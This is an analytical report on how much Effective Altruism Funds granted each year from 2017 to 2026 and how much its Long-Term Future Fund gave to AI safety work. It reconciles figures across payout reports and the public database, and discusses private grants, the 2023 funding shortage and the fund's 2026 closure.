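# How much Effective Altruism Funds granted each year, and how much went to AI safety, 2017–2026

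## The funds and the records of their grants

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) collects donations into four pooled funds and makes grants from them. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with limited resources. Donors choose a fund, each of which covers a broad cause, and a small team of mostly part-time fund managers decides who receives the grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement's groups, conferences and online forum, set out the plan in 2017 in *Introducing the EA Funds*. CEA argued for specialisation, with a few people researching donations in depth so that everyone else could do other work.

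The four funds differ in grant size as well as subject. The Global Health and Development Fund makes a few large grants. In 2019, for example, it gave about $1 million to Fortify Health, which adds micronutrients to food. The Animal Welfare Fund supports work to improve the lives of farmed animals and end factory farming, and gives some money to work on wild animals and invertebrates. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) supports the movement itself by funding local groups, giving platforms and career advice. It appears in older documents as the EA Community Fund or the EA Meta Fund.

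The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made mostly small grants to reduce existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It could fund anything that might improve the distant future, but its outgoing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that in recent years it had mostly funded work on AI risk. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund's grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page.

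CEA ran EA Funds from 2017 to 2020. The two then separated, although EA Funds kept CEA's operational support and, according to *Giving What We Can and EA Funds now operate independently*, CEA's board continued to oversee it. Caleb Parikh, the project lead of EA Funds, and two CEA executives announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that the organisations would reunite, with a target date of 1 July 2025. Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed both projects, was called CEA until 2022, so "CEA" in an old payout report may mean that charity rather than the team that ran conferences.

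### From application to published figure

Fund managers recommend grants, and the host organisation decides whether it can lawfully and sensibly pay them. In December 2019, Sam Deere, who then led EA Funds, described how CEA handled each recommendation. It confirmed that the grant was within the fund's scope, screened it for large downside risks, did the legal checks and submitted it to the board of trustees, which had to approve it before payment. The 2025 merger kept this division of roles between managers and host.

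A grant to Alexander Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), shows how the steps affect the totals. The grant was for a year's stipend of $220,000. Oliver Habryka evaluated the application and recommended it because he rated the quality of Turner's work highly, despite doubts about the direction of the research. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers the LTFF's grants since January 2022, lists this one as approved but not yet paid. Such a grant counts as recommended but not as paid out, so adding the recommended total from one report to the paid total from the next may count it twice.

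"Referred" is a third category, and a looser one. It means that the managers passed an application to another funder for evaluation. The other funder might pay or might not, and either way the money is not the fund's. The next LTFF report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, uses the same terms, so the two periods can stand side by side:

| LTFF grants | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
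|---|---|---|
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6,290,550 |
| Paid out | $12.16 million (327 grants) | $5,363,105 (141 grants) |
| Referred to other funders | 2 grants, $0.501 million | at least 2 grants, no amount given |
| Public report with the name removed | no separate figure | 25 grantees, $790,251 |
| No public report | 52 grantees, $1.41 million | 13 grantees, $529,819 |

The gap between the amounts recommended and paid is about 6% in the first period and 15% in the second, when the managers approved 159 applications and the fund had paid 141. The heading of the first report gives a third figure, $12.6 million, which matches neither total, so the same page has three different figures for what the LTFF granted over those sixteen months.

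Recommended grants can also drop out of the fund's total altogether. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) lists $923,150 in grants that the LTFF's managers recommended in the spring of 2019, but EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) gives a final figure of $875,150, for 21 grantees. Two grants account for the difference. One was $28,000 to give copies of a *Harry Potter* fan novel to winners of mathematics olympiads, which a private donor paid for before CEA had reached a decision. The other was $20,000 to Lauren Lee for work on burnout among effective altruists. CEA found that the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the following round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor funded the project instead.

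Applicants also withdraw or find money elsewhere. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists $415,697 in grants and, separately, recommendations that the LTFF did not end up funding. These include $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. That grant would have raised the round's total by more than a third.

EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) covers a round in which the LTFF made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 and expected up to $220,000 of that to be returned. The total includes the money that may be returned, but excludes $26,500 that the fund had reserved for possible later spending and $120,000 in referrals to private funders. The EAIF also kept referrals separate later that year, and *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2021) lists five referred grants, worth $261,530, in a separate section.

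The legal checks also influenced which grants managers put forward, and the figures don't show the ones they held back. In announcing the closure, the LTFF's outgoing lead wrote that grants to individuals, to companies and to work near policy advocacy took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the host, and that he had come to take those limits into account when deciding which grants to consider.

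### Three records of the same grants

For the early years, the best source is a list of every grant from all four funds, with date, recipient and amount. It begins in March 2017 with $14,838 from the LTFF to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and ends in February 2021, by which time the four funds had granted $27,559,272. The Global Health and Development Fund granted nearly half of that, and the LTFF granted $4,236,804. The dates make it possible to total the grants by calendar year without estimating. The list leaves out the two rejected recommendations of spring 2019, which suggests that it records payments rather than proposals.

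The list agrees with the payout reports most of the time. Its LTFF entries for April 2019 match the report to the dollar, and those for August 2019 fall $80 short, presumably because of an error. For the spring 2020 round, EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) gives $488,350 and 13 grantees, but the list has 12 grants worth $552,900. The $64,550 difference, the reason for which is unclear, is large enough to noticeably change the yearly total of a fund that was then quite small.

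Payout reports, in which the fund managers describe what they granted and why, are by far the most detailed record. They show, for example, that two managers doubted a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites and that it passed on a vote, and how much went to grantees who wanted no publicity. But the periods they cover depend on the managers' workload, not the calendar. One of the two LTFF reports in the table covers January 2022 to April 2023 and the other covers May 2023 to March 2024, so calculating a figure for 2023 from the headline totals requires assuming how much of each total falls in that year. The reports also come out late. The LTFF's July 2021 report was posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in January 2022, and its December 2021 report in August 2022.

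Delays in publishing grants were one reason for the third record, the public grants database. Parikh launched it in October 2022 with *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*, explaining that payout reports took time he would rather his managers spent evaluating grants. He hoped entries would generally appear soon after payment. Each entry gives the fund, the grantee, the amount and a short summary of the project, and anyone can download the whole set. In April 2026, EA Funds' *Grants Database* listed 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 and none yet for 2026.

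Two things limit the database as a source of totals. It holds only public grants, so the $1.41 million and the $529,819 in the table's last row should be missing. It is also unclear how the database treats grants that the managers approved but the host never paid, because the page describes its contents as grants that EA Funds has "recommended", while Parikh had written of adding them after payment. Outside sites that draw on the database have the same gaps. One of them, *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026), uses a script to combine the published data of several effective altruist funders, so it can be no more complete than that data.

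In December 2023, almost a year after 2022 ended, the database was still missing more than half, by value, of the Global Health and Development Fund's 2022 grants. A newcomer to the movement downloaded it that month and charted grants by fund and year. The charts showed the fund granting $4.8 million in 2022, less than half of its roughly $10 million in 2021, and nothing in 2023. EA Funds asked the analyst to delay publishing while it updated the data, but the charts that came out in February 2024 still used the December download. Readers were soon discussing why the fund had shrunk. One suggestion was that donors now had better alternatives, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell's own funds. Others then compared the charts with the live database, which by then showed about $11 million for 2022, slightly more than in 2021, and $3.4 million for 2023. In later figures too, an apparent fall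 in the most recent year or two may only reflect missing entries.

EA Funds also has a public dashboard with charts of donations and payouts. The donation charts cannot be used to check the grants, because they are incomplete and because a fund can hold a donation for months before granting it. An EA Funds employee confirmed, in reply to the same analysis, that the charts leave out institutional money and that some of the largest individual donors give by routes the charts do not cover. Bergal and colleagues estimated that one institution, the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. The payout chart does measure grants, but it carried a warning that the data for 2024 might be incomplete.

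### Private grants and the objection to them

For an anonymised grant, EA Funds publishes the amount and purpose but not the grantee's name, so an outsider can still count the grant and assign it to a cause. Other grants have no public report, and only their combined total is known. These unreported grants made up about 12% of the money that the LTFF paid out between January 2022 and April 2023, and about 10% in the following eleven months. A breakdown by cause that relies on public entries has to leave that money out or guess which causes it went to.

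In late 2021, EA Funds announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that grantees could choose to have no public report at all. Asya Bergal, then chair of the LTFF, explained in the discussion that followed that several people had told the fund they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some worried about future employers, and others might want money for mental health support and not want that widely known. She judged that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

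Devon Fritz replied that the fund could withhold names and still publish its spending by category, for instance $100,000 in a quarter on mental health support for individuals. Otherwise, he argued, donors who thought such grants were a poor way to improve the long-term future would never learn that they were funding them. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories.

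The argument intensified after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed amid fraud. Critics called the fund a black box and said they could not tell whether managers were paying their friends. One critic made the narrower and harder-to-answer point that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, was recommending these funds to "most people", who are in no position to judge whether a particular fund manager deserves their trust.

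Parikh replied that the vast majority of grantees accept public reports and that trustees oversee large grants. Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager, told sceptics that they should probably give elsewhere if they were not comfortable relying on the managers' judgement. He added that proving the absence of fraud was a job for auditors, not something he could do in a comment thread. These are fair replies to the charge of fraud, for which nobody had offered evidence. They are weaker replies to Fritz's complaint that donors could not see what kind of work they were funding.

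Parikh also wrote that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so that ordinary donors would not fund projects they could not see. This fits poorly with the LTFF's own figures for the same sixteen months, in which Bergal and colleagues counted 52 grantees that the fund supported itself without public reports, and only two referrals.

Another proposal was to let donors restrict their gifts to public grants. Parikh thought this would change nothing, because private grants were few and other donors' money would cover them. That holds only while few donors take up the option. Zhang later considered a case where a tenth of grants are private and four fifths of donations exclude them. Half of the remaining donors' money would then go to private grants, which he assumed they would not like.

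Zhang also expressed doubts about private grants in the report for May 2023 to March 2024. He wrote that their original purpose, to protect sensitive personal matters and occasionally dangerous information, had been "somewhat eroded", and that some grantees plausibly asked for anonymity only because a public funding source can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed with him. The Transformative AI Fund has since adopted a policy close to the one Fritz proposed in 2021. Under the plan in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), private grants will stay out of the database but will count in regular public reports that give totals by cause and grant size. The first report is due before the end of 2026.

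## Yearly grant totals, 2017 to 2026

The LTFF granted less than $15,000 in 2017, about $9 million in 2022, and probably $3 million to $4 million a year by the time it closed. The EAIF rose and fell more sharply, from $1.9 million in 2020 to $11.3 million in 2022 and back to $1.4 million in 2024. No single source gives these totals year by year, so the table combines the early grant list, the payout reports and some estimates.

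"Exact" figures are sums of individual dated grants. "Reported" figures come from totals the funds published for the year or for periods within it. "Estimated" figures divide the total for a longer period by month.

| Year | LTFF | LTFF grants | EAIF | EAIF grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $14,838 (exact) | 1 | none listed | 0 |
| 2018 | $1,012,502 (exact) | 9 | $738,082 (exact) | 12 |
| 2019 | $1,761,767 (exact) | 50 | $1,308,000 (exact) | 23 |
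| 2020 | $1,447,697 (exact) | 34 | $1,871,000 (exact) | 23 |
| 2021 | $4,714,841 (reported) | 79 | $5,367,465 (reported) | 136 |
| 2022 | $9.1 million (estimated) | about 245 | $11,265,585 (reported) | 264 |
| 2023 | $6.9 million (estimated) | about 185 | $3.2 million (estimated) | about 115 |
| 2024 | $4.4 million (rough estimate) | about 100 | $1,424,583 (reported) | 40 |
| 2025 | $3.3 million (rough estimate) | about 70 | $2.8 million (the fund's forecast) | at least 34 |
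| 2026 | $2.3 million to August (rough estimate) | about 50 | none published | none published |

From 2022 onwards, the LTFF column shows money paid out, but the EAIF figures for 2022 and 2023 are recommendations, because the EAIF published no payment total for 2022. The EAIF's 2022 figure is also larger than the LTFF's recommendations for that year, which come to about $9.8 million.

### 2017 to 2020

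The early grant list's only entries for 2021 are two global health grants, so for the LTFF and the EAIF it stops at the end of 2020 and does not overlap with their 2021 reports. The yearly sums match the totals that the list itself gives for each fund:

- LTFF: $14,838 + $1,012,502 + $1,761,767 + $1,447,697 = $4,236,804
- EAIF: $738,082 + $1,308,000 + $1,871,000 = $3,917,082

EA Funds' rounded figure of $1.4 million for the LTFF's spending in 2020 also fits. The 2020 total is the least certain of these because the payout report and the list differ by an unexplained $64,550 for that spring's round. If the report is right, the LTFF's total for the year is about 4% too high.

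In 2018, the funds' first full year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, received $528,994, or 52% of what the LTFF granted. Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their proceeds to charity, received 56% of what the EAIF granted. In 2019 the LTFF made 50 grants, up from nine in 2018, and its average grant fell from about $112,500 to $35,200.

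The EAIF's total grew by 77% in 2019 and 43% in 2020, while the LTFF's fell by 18% in 2020. The LTFF was therefore the smaller of the two funds just before both began to grow quickly.

### 2021

The LTFF granted 3.3 times as much in 2021 as in 2020, and the EAIF granted 2.9 times as much.

The LTFF's 2021 total comes from three payout reports. The spring report lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists another 18 worth $982,469. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) covers the rest of the year, with $2,081,577 going to 34 grantees. Leaving out the July report, which is easy to overlook, would make the year's total 21% too low.

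No grant appears in more than one of the three reports. One recipient, Effective Altruism Switzerland, is in both the July and December reports, but the grants were for different summer research programmes, one for $11,094 and the other for $305,000.

The total of $4,714,841 is still not quite what the fund spent:

- The spring total includes the $220,000 that the LTFF might get back. More than half of that depended on another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had agreed that the first $120,000 of any grant it made to David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge would go to the LTFF instead.
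- One July grantee, Dan Hendrycks, ended up not taking his $10,000.
- The heading of the December report gives $2,123,577, which is $42,000 more than the text.
- The December count of 34 seems to include two grants, worth $110,000, that private funders paid for. The report describes 32 grants, including those two, and leaves out two more at the grantees' request. It is unclear whether the dollar total includes the $110,000 as well.

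Together, these put the LTFF's 2021 spending between $4.4 million and $4.8 million. Adding up grants from their original descriptions can produce a larger error. For example, the July report describes a $572,000 forecasting tournament on existential risks, but the LTFF paid only $200,000 of this and another donor covered the rest.

The EAIF's total for the year also comes from three reports. EA Funds lists 26 grants worth $1,221,178 for the first quarter, although the individual amounts add up to $10,000 more. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) recommended 42 grants worth $1,700,346 between May and August, and Daniel and colleagues reported 68 worth $2,445,941 for September to December. The May to August report covers applications received before 3 August, and the fund left one late decision for the next report, so these periods should not overlap either.

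In spring 2021, the LTFF's managers expected to be able to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, and the EAIF's managers expected to find $3 million to $6 million of worthwhile grants. Both funds' grant totals for the year fell within those ranges.

### The LTFF from 2022 to March 2024

The LTFF's later reports cover periods of different lengths, so monthly rates are the fairest way to compare them. The last row of this table is an estimate.

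| Period | LTFF paid out | Grants | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.71 million | 79 | $0.39 million |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | 327 | $0.76 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36 million | 141 | $0.49 million |
| April 2024 to closure | about $8.5 million | about 180 | about $0.30 million |

Between the second and third periods, the monthly rate fell by 36%. Measured by recommended rather than paid amounts, it fell by 30%, from $0.81 million to $0.57 million. The LTFF made fewer grants, down from about 20 a month to 13, while the average grant stayed at $37,000 to $38,000. Even after this fall, the fund paid out more each month than in 2021.

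The simplest way to estimate calendar-year totals is to assume that the fund spent evenly within each period. For 2022, this gives twelve months at $0.76 million, or $9.1 million. For 2023, it gives four months at $0.76 million and eight at $0.49 million, or $6.9 million. The total fell by only 24% because a third of 2023 belongs to the earlier period, when monthly spending was higher.

Spending was uneven, and the real fall was probably steeper. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the LTFF had spent about $1 million a month in March, April and May 2023. The next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May. If the fund spent $1 million that month, it averaged only $0.44 million a month over the other ten months in that report, so its monthly spending fell by more than half around the middle of 2023.

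These figures change the estimates to $8.7 million for 2022 and $7.5 million for 2023. The drop between the two calendar years shrinks to 14%, so the yearly totals don't show most of the drop within 2023, which was over 50%.

Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* gives $6.67 million for 2023, slightly below both of these estimates. The figure is plausible, but the page is not a reliable source. Its 19.3% acceptance rate for 2023 is the one that Zhang and colleagues reported for May 2023 to March 2024, so at least one of its "2023" figures is not for the calendar year. It also puts the fund's giving since 2017 at "over $20 million", although the LTFF had paid out about $26.5 million by March 2024. The table therefore relies on the payout reports.

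### The LTFF after March 2024

The best evidence for the fund's last two years or so is the total published when it closed. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Subtracting the 641 grants worth $26.5 million in the early list and the later reports leaves about 180 grants worth about $8.5 million for April 2024 onwards.

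Spread over the 28 months to the end of July 2026, this is about $0.30 million a month, 60% below the average for January 2022 to April 2023. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) mentions a pause in grantmaking across the organisation from 1 June to 31 July 2025. Excluding those two months, the rate is $0.33 million a month, which the first table uses to divide the money between 2024, 2025 and 2026. This division is little more than a guess, because the closing total would be the same even if the LTFF had given twice as much in one of those years as in another.

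The subtraction also assumes that the closing total and the payout reports count the same grants, and they may not. If the $35 million includes grants that managers approved but the host never paid, the correct subtraction uses the recommended amounts and leaves $6.8 million. If the $35 million comes from the public database and omits grants without public reports, the earlier periods should exclude them too, which raises the remainder to about $10.5 million. The monthly rate could therefore be anywhere from $0.24 million to $0.37 million. That whole range is below the previous period's $0.49 million, so the LTFF almost certainly kept shrinking after March 2024, although it's hard to say by how much.

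EA Funds' public database page shows no sums, and its count of 1,591 grants looks too low. By the figures above, the LTFF and the EAIF had made about 1,400 grants by the end of 2025, which leaves fewer than 200 for the other two funds. The early list already has 149 grants from these two by February 2021, and the Animal Welfare Fund reported 21 grantees for the second half of 2025. That leaves almost no grants for the Animal Welfare Fund in the four years between. Some of the gap will be private grants, but a total from the database would still be a minimum.

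When it closed, the LTFF still had about $3.7 million, roughly a year's worth of grants at its recent pace. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers planned to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, partly through a new joint funding platform called Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. The $35 million covers grants already made, so it presumably excludes this money, and the LTFF's final total could reach nearly $39 million. The seed grant could easily be counted twice, once as a grant from the LTFF and again when the new fund pays it out.

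### The EAIF after 2021

In 2022, the EAIF received 595 applications for $77.8 million and recommended 264 of them, for a total of $11,265,585 (Barnes and Zhang, 2023, *June 2023*). The total was more than double the 2021 amount and about 40% of the roughly $28 million that the fund granted, or expected to grant, from 2018 to 2025.

The same report covers January 2022 to June 2023, but the $2,079,927 in total grants and 83 grantees in its heading are for the 2023 part alone. Yearly totals compiled from the payout reports' headings would therefore leave out all of 2022, the EAIF's largest year.

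The next report, *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), covers the nine and a half months from 16 June 2023. In that time the EAIF recommended $1,697,882 and paid $1,386,854, in 41 grants. Six and a half of those months fall in 2023, so that year's proportional share of the recommendations is about $1.2 million. Adding the $2.1 million from earlier in the year gives the table's $3.2 million. That total may be slightly too low, because the figures from Barnes and Zhang stop on 5 June, when the fund was still evaluating 34 applications, and this report starts eleven days later.

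The EAIF shrank much more than the LTFF. It recommended $0.94 million a month in 2022, about $0.40 million a month in early 2023, and $0.18 million a month from mid-June 2023 to March 2024, which was 81% below the 2022 rate.

In a 2025 fundraising post on the EA Forum, Harri Besceli, one of the EAIF's two fund managers, reported that the fund made 40 grants totaling $1.4 million in 2024. His breakdown by type of project adds up to $1,424,583. The March 2024 report also covers the first three months of 2024, so adding the two totals would count those months twice.

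For 2025 he reported 34 grants worth $2.4 million so far and expected another $0.4 million by the end of the year. If that forecast was right, the fund's giving roughly doubled, though the number of grants did not. The average grant rose from about $36,000 in 2024 to $71,000 in 2025, so a few large grants could account for much of the increase.

The EAIF has not published a total for 2026. Besceli expected the fund to start the year with about $0.9 million and wrote that it would need to raise another $1.9 million to match its 2025 level.

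## Why grantmaking grew, shrank and changed hands

The amount a fund grants in a year equals the number of applications it receives, times the share it funds, times the average grant. When a fund has less money, it grants less mainly because its managers fund a smaller share of applications.

Asya Bergal compared two years of the LTFF's work in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), which she wrote as she prepared to step down as chair. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Applications had grown by a factor of 4.2 and the share funded by a factor of 1.9, from 16% to 30%, while the average grant had shrunk by about a tenth. Multiplying these gives the sevenfold growth in the total:

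- 4.2 × 1.9 × 0.9 ≈ 7

### More applications and larger donors

The LTFF received about 18 applications a month in 2020. According to Bergal and colleagues, the average rose to 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. One reason was that the fund had replaced its three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, so people could apply whenever they needed money. Applications rose further after FTX collapsed in November 2022, presumably because some applicants had lost other funding.

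The fund's staffing did not keep up. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. The median applicant waited 29 days for a decision, but some waited far longer, and Bergal put the average at 54 days. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, replied that new organisations with large budgets took particularly long to evaluate, so the fund was more likely to support individuals. That may be why the average grant stayed below $40,000 while the total grew so much.

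Small donors could not pay for all this, so the LTFF applied to larger funders in the second half of 2021. At the end of that year it received $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), according to the December 2021 report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The two grants total exactly $4 million, so Open Philanthropy may have been topping up the other grant to an agreed figure. That total is about 85% of what the LTFF granted in 2021. Bergal expected the fund to rely mainly on larger funders from then on.

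EA Funds staff have published two figures for Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Bergal and colleagues put it at about 45%, while Zhang and Parikh gave 40% in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023). The LTFF received $7.4 million that year, so the two figures differ by less than $0.4 million. The LTFF granted roughly $9 million, so it was already spending its reserves. The EAIF received $10 million, 84% of it from Open Philanthropy, and also recommended more in grants than it received.

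### The funding bar

LTFF managers give each application a numerical rating and fund those above a threshold called the funding bar. In August 2023 the fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* to show donors what the bar meant in practice. It describes fictional but representative grants and sorts them by how much the LTFF would have to raise over six months before it could fund them.

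The LTFF's managers raised the bar for funding at the end of 2022 because less money was available for longtermist projects overall. If their ratings were consistent over time, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Spending still rose after this first increase because the fund was receiving many more applications. It spent about $1 million a month in spring 2023, well above its 2022 average.

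Later increases did reduce it. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the managers raised the bar several more times in 2023 because the LTFF itself was short of cash, and that it peaked around September. The share of applications that the LTFF funded fell sharply:

| Period | Applications a month | Share funded | Share funded, without desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 16% | not published |
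| July to December 2021 | 35 | not published | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 74 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

Desk rejections are applications that managers turn down without a full evaluation, often because they have nothing to do with the fund. The acceptance rate in the last column, which excludes desk rejections, fell even more steeply than the overall rate. So managers were rejecting a larger share of the applications they fully evaluated, and an increase in irrelevant applications can't alone explain the decline.

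The drop from 37.4% to 19.3% may still overstate the change. The LTFF received almost 1,200 applications from January 2022 to April 2023 and paid 327 grants (28%). The published 37.4% presumably excludes undecided and withdrawn applications. It is unclear whether the 19.3% does too, so the share funded fell by between a third and a half. The number of applications hardly changed, so the LTFF granted less mainly because its bar for funding was higher.

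### The shortage of 2023

On 3 July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending. Its managers wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. In the meantime they put on hold the weakest grants, about 40% of those they would otherwise have made. Some applicants learned of this only from the public report, and one had emailed twice in four months without getting a reply.

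At the start of August, EA Funds announced in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that it was separating from Open Philanthropy. The two had close ties. Bergal and Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, both worked at Open Philanthropy, and their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' host charity and advised Parikh. Both chairs agreed to step down. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant to the funds with six months of donation matching, offering each fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

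EA Funds expected the LTFF to receive about $720,000 in ordinary donations over those six months. The match would raise that to $2.16 million, but the managers thought they could spend $6 million well. EA Funds calculated that another $1.27 million in donations would close the gap. That estimate was too low, because matching all the donations would have cost Open Philanthropy nearly $4 million, more than its limit. With the limit, the LTFF needed about $1.8 million in additional donations. When Zhang and Parikh appealed to donors at the end of August, they asked for $2 million beyond what they already expected, including $200,000 for operating costs.

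Donors questioned how urgently the funds needed money. Parikh guessed that $100 in August would be as useful to the funds as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a reader, pointed out that many grants were stipends lasting six to twelve months, so the LTFF could pay half now and the rest once large donors returned. Daniel Eth, one of the managers, replied that more money would allow more grants rather than larger ones, and that promising delayed payments would create many problems. Zhang added that the funds could borrow against firm promises but could not plan around money that might never come.

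Two weeks after the appeal, Zhang no longer considered either fund "very funding constrained" for the next six months. The LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, which would let it spend about $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. Donors had used up the LTFF's match by 21 December, and by spring 2024 the managers had lowered the bar for grants to roughly its early 2023 level, but the fund's spending stayed well below the 2022 rate.

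### Explanations for the shortage

Zhang and Parikh thought donations fell largely because FTX collapsed, which had left other longtermist organisations with funding gaps that donors might fill first. They also blamed a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. They had no survey of donors to support these guesses.

FTX's collapse probably explains only part of the LTFF's funding shortage. The fund had spent more than it took in during 2022 and had done little to find new donors. Parikh estimated that EA Funds spent about 100 times as much time evaluating grants as fundraising. A fund run this way was likely to run short eventually, but the collapse made the shortage more sudden and brought in more applicants just as money became scarce.

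Open Philanthropy's motives are harder to establish. EA Funds said that more independence would make small projects less reliant on a single funder, let people feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and reduce the harm that either organisation's mistakes did to the other. Zabel added that donors should not read the match as a strong endorsement of the funds. Michael St. Jules, commenting on the August appeal, suggested that the match might be a final exit grant. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar so far that about half of its past longtermist grants would have failed it, and he thought EA Funds might no longer clear it either. Parikh instead saw the match and earlier large grants as some evidence that Open Philanthropy preferred the funds to its alternatives. Neither organisation confirmed St. Jules's theory, and the published reasons are enough to explain the decision.

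The change did not immediately reduce Open Philanthropy's funding for the LTFF. The full match of $3.5 million was slightly more than the $3.0 million to $3.3 million Open Philanthropy had provided in all of 2022. By the time of the 2025 merger, however, Caleb and colleagues wrote that Open Philanthropy paid for EA Funds' operations but not its grants, which fits the LTFF's continued decline after March 2024.

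### The EAIF's different problem

The EAIF lost Open Philanthropy's funding much faster. It had received about $8.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but by 21 December 2023 its donors had earned only $1.3 million of the available match. *EA Funds organisational update* predicted that they would not earn the rest before the offer ended in January. This drop in funding of about 85% is close to the 81% fall in the EAIF's monthly grantmaking, and is probably the main reason for it.

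The EAIF also stopped accepting applications from university groups, and a notice directed them to Open Philanthropy and CEA instead. Some of the work it had once funded therefore continued with money from other sources.

By late 2024 the EAIF lacked good applications rather than money. Besceli reported in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024) that the fund had $3.3 million available, more than twice what it expected to grant that year, and that extra donations wouldn't change its immediate decisions. Jamie Harris, the other fund manager, wrote in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for* that he had met people with promising projects who didn't know they could apply.

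The managers then contacted promising applicants directly and ran a workshop, which together took less than a week of full-time work. In May 2025 they announced in *Update: EAIF is now more funding constrained* that grantmaking had risen significantly and that they could make more grants if they had more money. They attributed the rise to their outreach and to Open Philanthropy's withdrawal from some areas, which had led established projects to apply to the EAIF. One of these, a training programme that asked not to be named, received $393,510. Ark Philanthropy, a new adviser to very wealthy donors, applied because of the outreach and received $280,265. If both grants date from 2025, they make up more than a quarter of the $2.4 million that the fund had granted by November, and explain much of the rise in its average grant. The managers had raised their bar for funding only slightly.

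The EAIF was using up its savings to pay for the increase. In *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (2025), Besceli reported that the fund had $1.3 million in November 2025, $2 million less than a year earlier. It had made about $2.7 million in grants over those twelve months, so donors must have given it only about $0.7 million, about a quarter of what it granted.

### The payment pause of 2025

The next interruption came in June and July 2025, when EA Funds processed no new grant recommendations because Effective Ventures was winding down and EA Funds and CEA had to move into new legal entities. EA Funds (2025) announced that people whose grants managers had recommended by 1 June had to complete the legal checks by 10 June or wait until August to be paid. EA Funds staff confirmed that managers would keep evaluating applications during the pause.

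The delay lasted longer for some applicants. After the pause, EA Funds announced in *Evaluation Process Update* that the LTFF and the EAIF would prioritise nonprofits registered in the US or UK, and asked individuals and other organisations to allow extra time. The Animal Welfare Fund had no such restriction. The new priority probably affected the LTFF most, because so many of its grants went to individuals.

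### The closure of the LTFF

In April 2026 the new director of EA Funds wrote that part-time managers had left some applicants waiting too long and had done too little fundraising. Under full-time leadership, the Animal Welfare Fund had increased its annual fundraising from about $3 million to $10 million in just over a year, and the director wanted the same for the other funds. EA Funds planned to hire a full-time LTFF leader, who would write a new strategy and probably rename the fund.

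On 11 August the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping back and that the fund would close. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that few others had funded AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017, but that several funders now made many grants for technical research, policy and career changes. An earlier appeal, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, had argued that the fund should continue "until other organizations step up", which by Parikh's account they had now done. Lack of money was not the reason this time, since the LTFF had about $3.7 million left.

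He also disagreed with EA Funds' faith in full-time grantmakers, arguing that people who spend all their time evaluating grants rarely develop deep views of their own because they have too little contact with the work they fund. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who mostly did research or ran organisations. The Animal Welfare Fund's success shows that full-time leaders can raise more money, but not that they choose better grants, so it doesn't settle this disagreement. The managers also had other projects they considered more valuable. The legal difficulties of making unusual grants through CEA were a further reason, though Parikh called CEA's caution reasonable.

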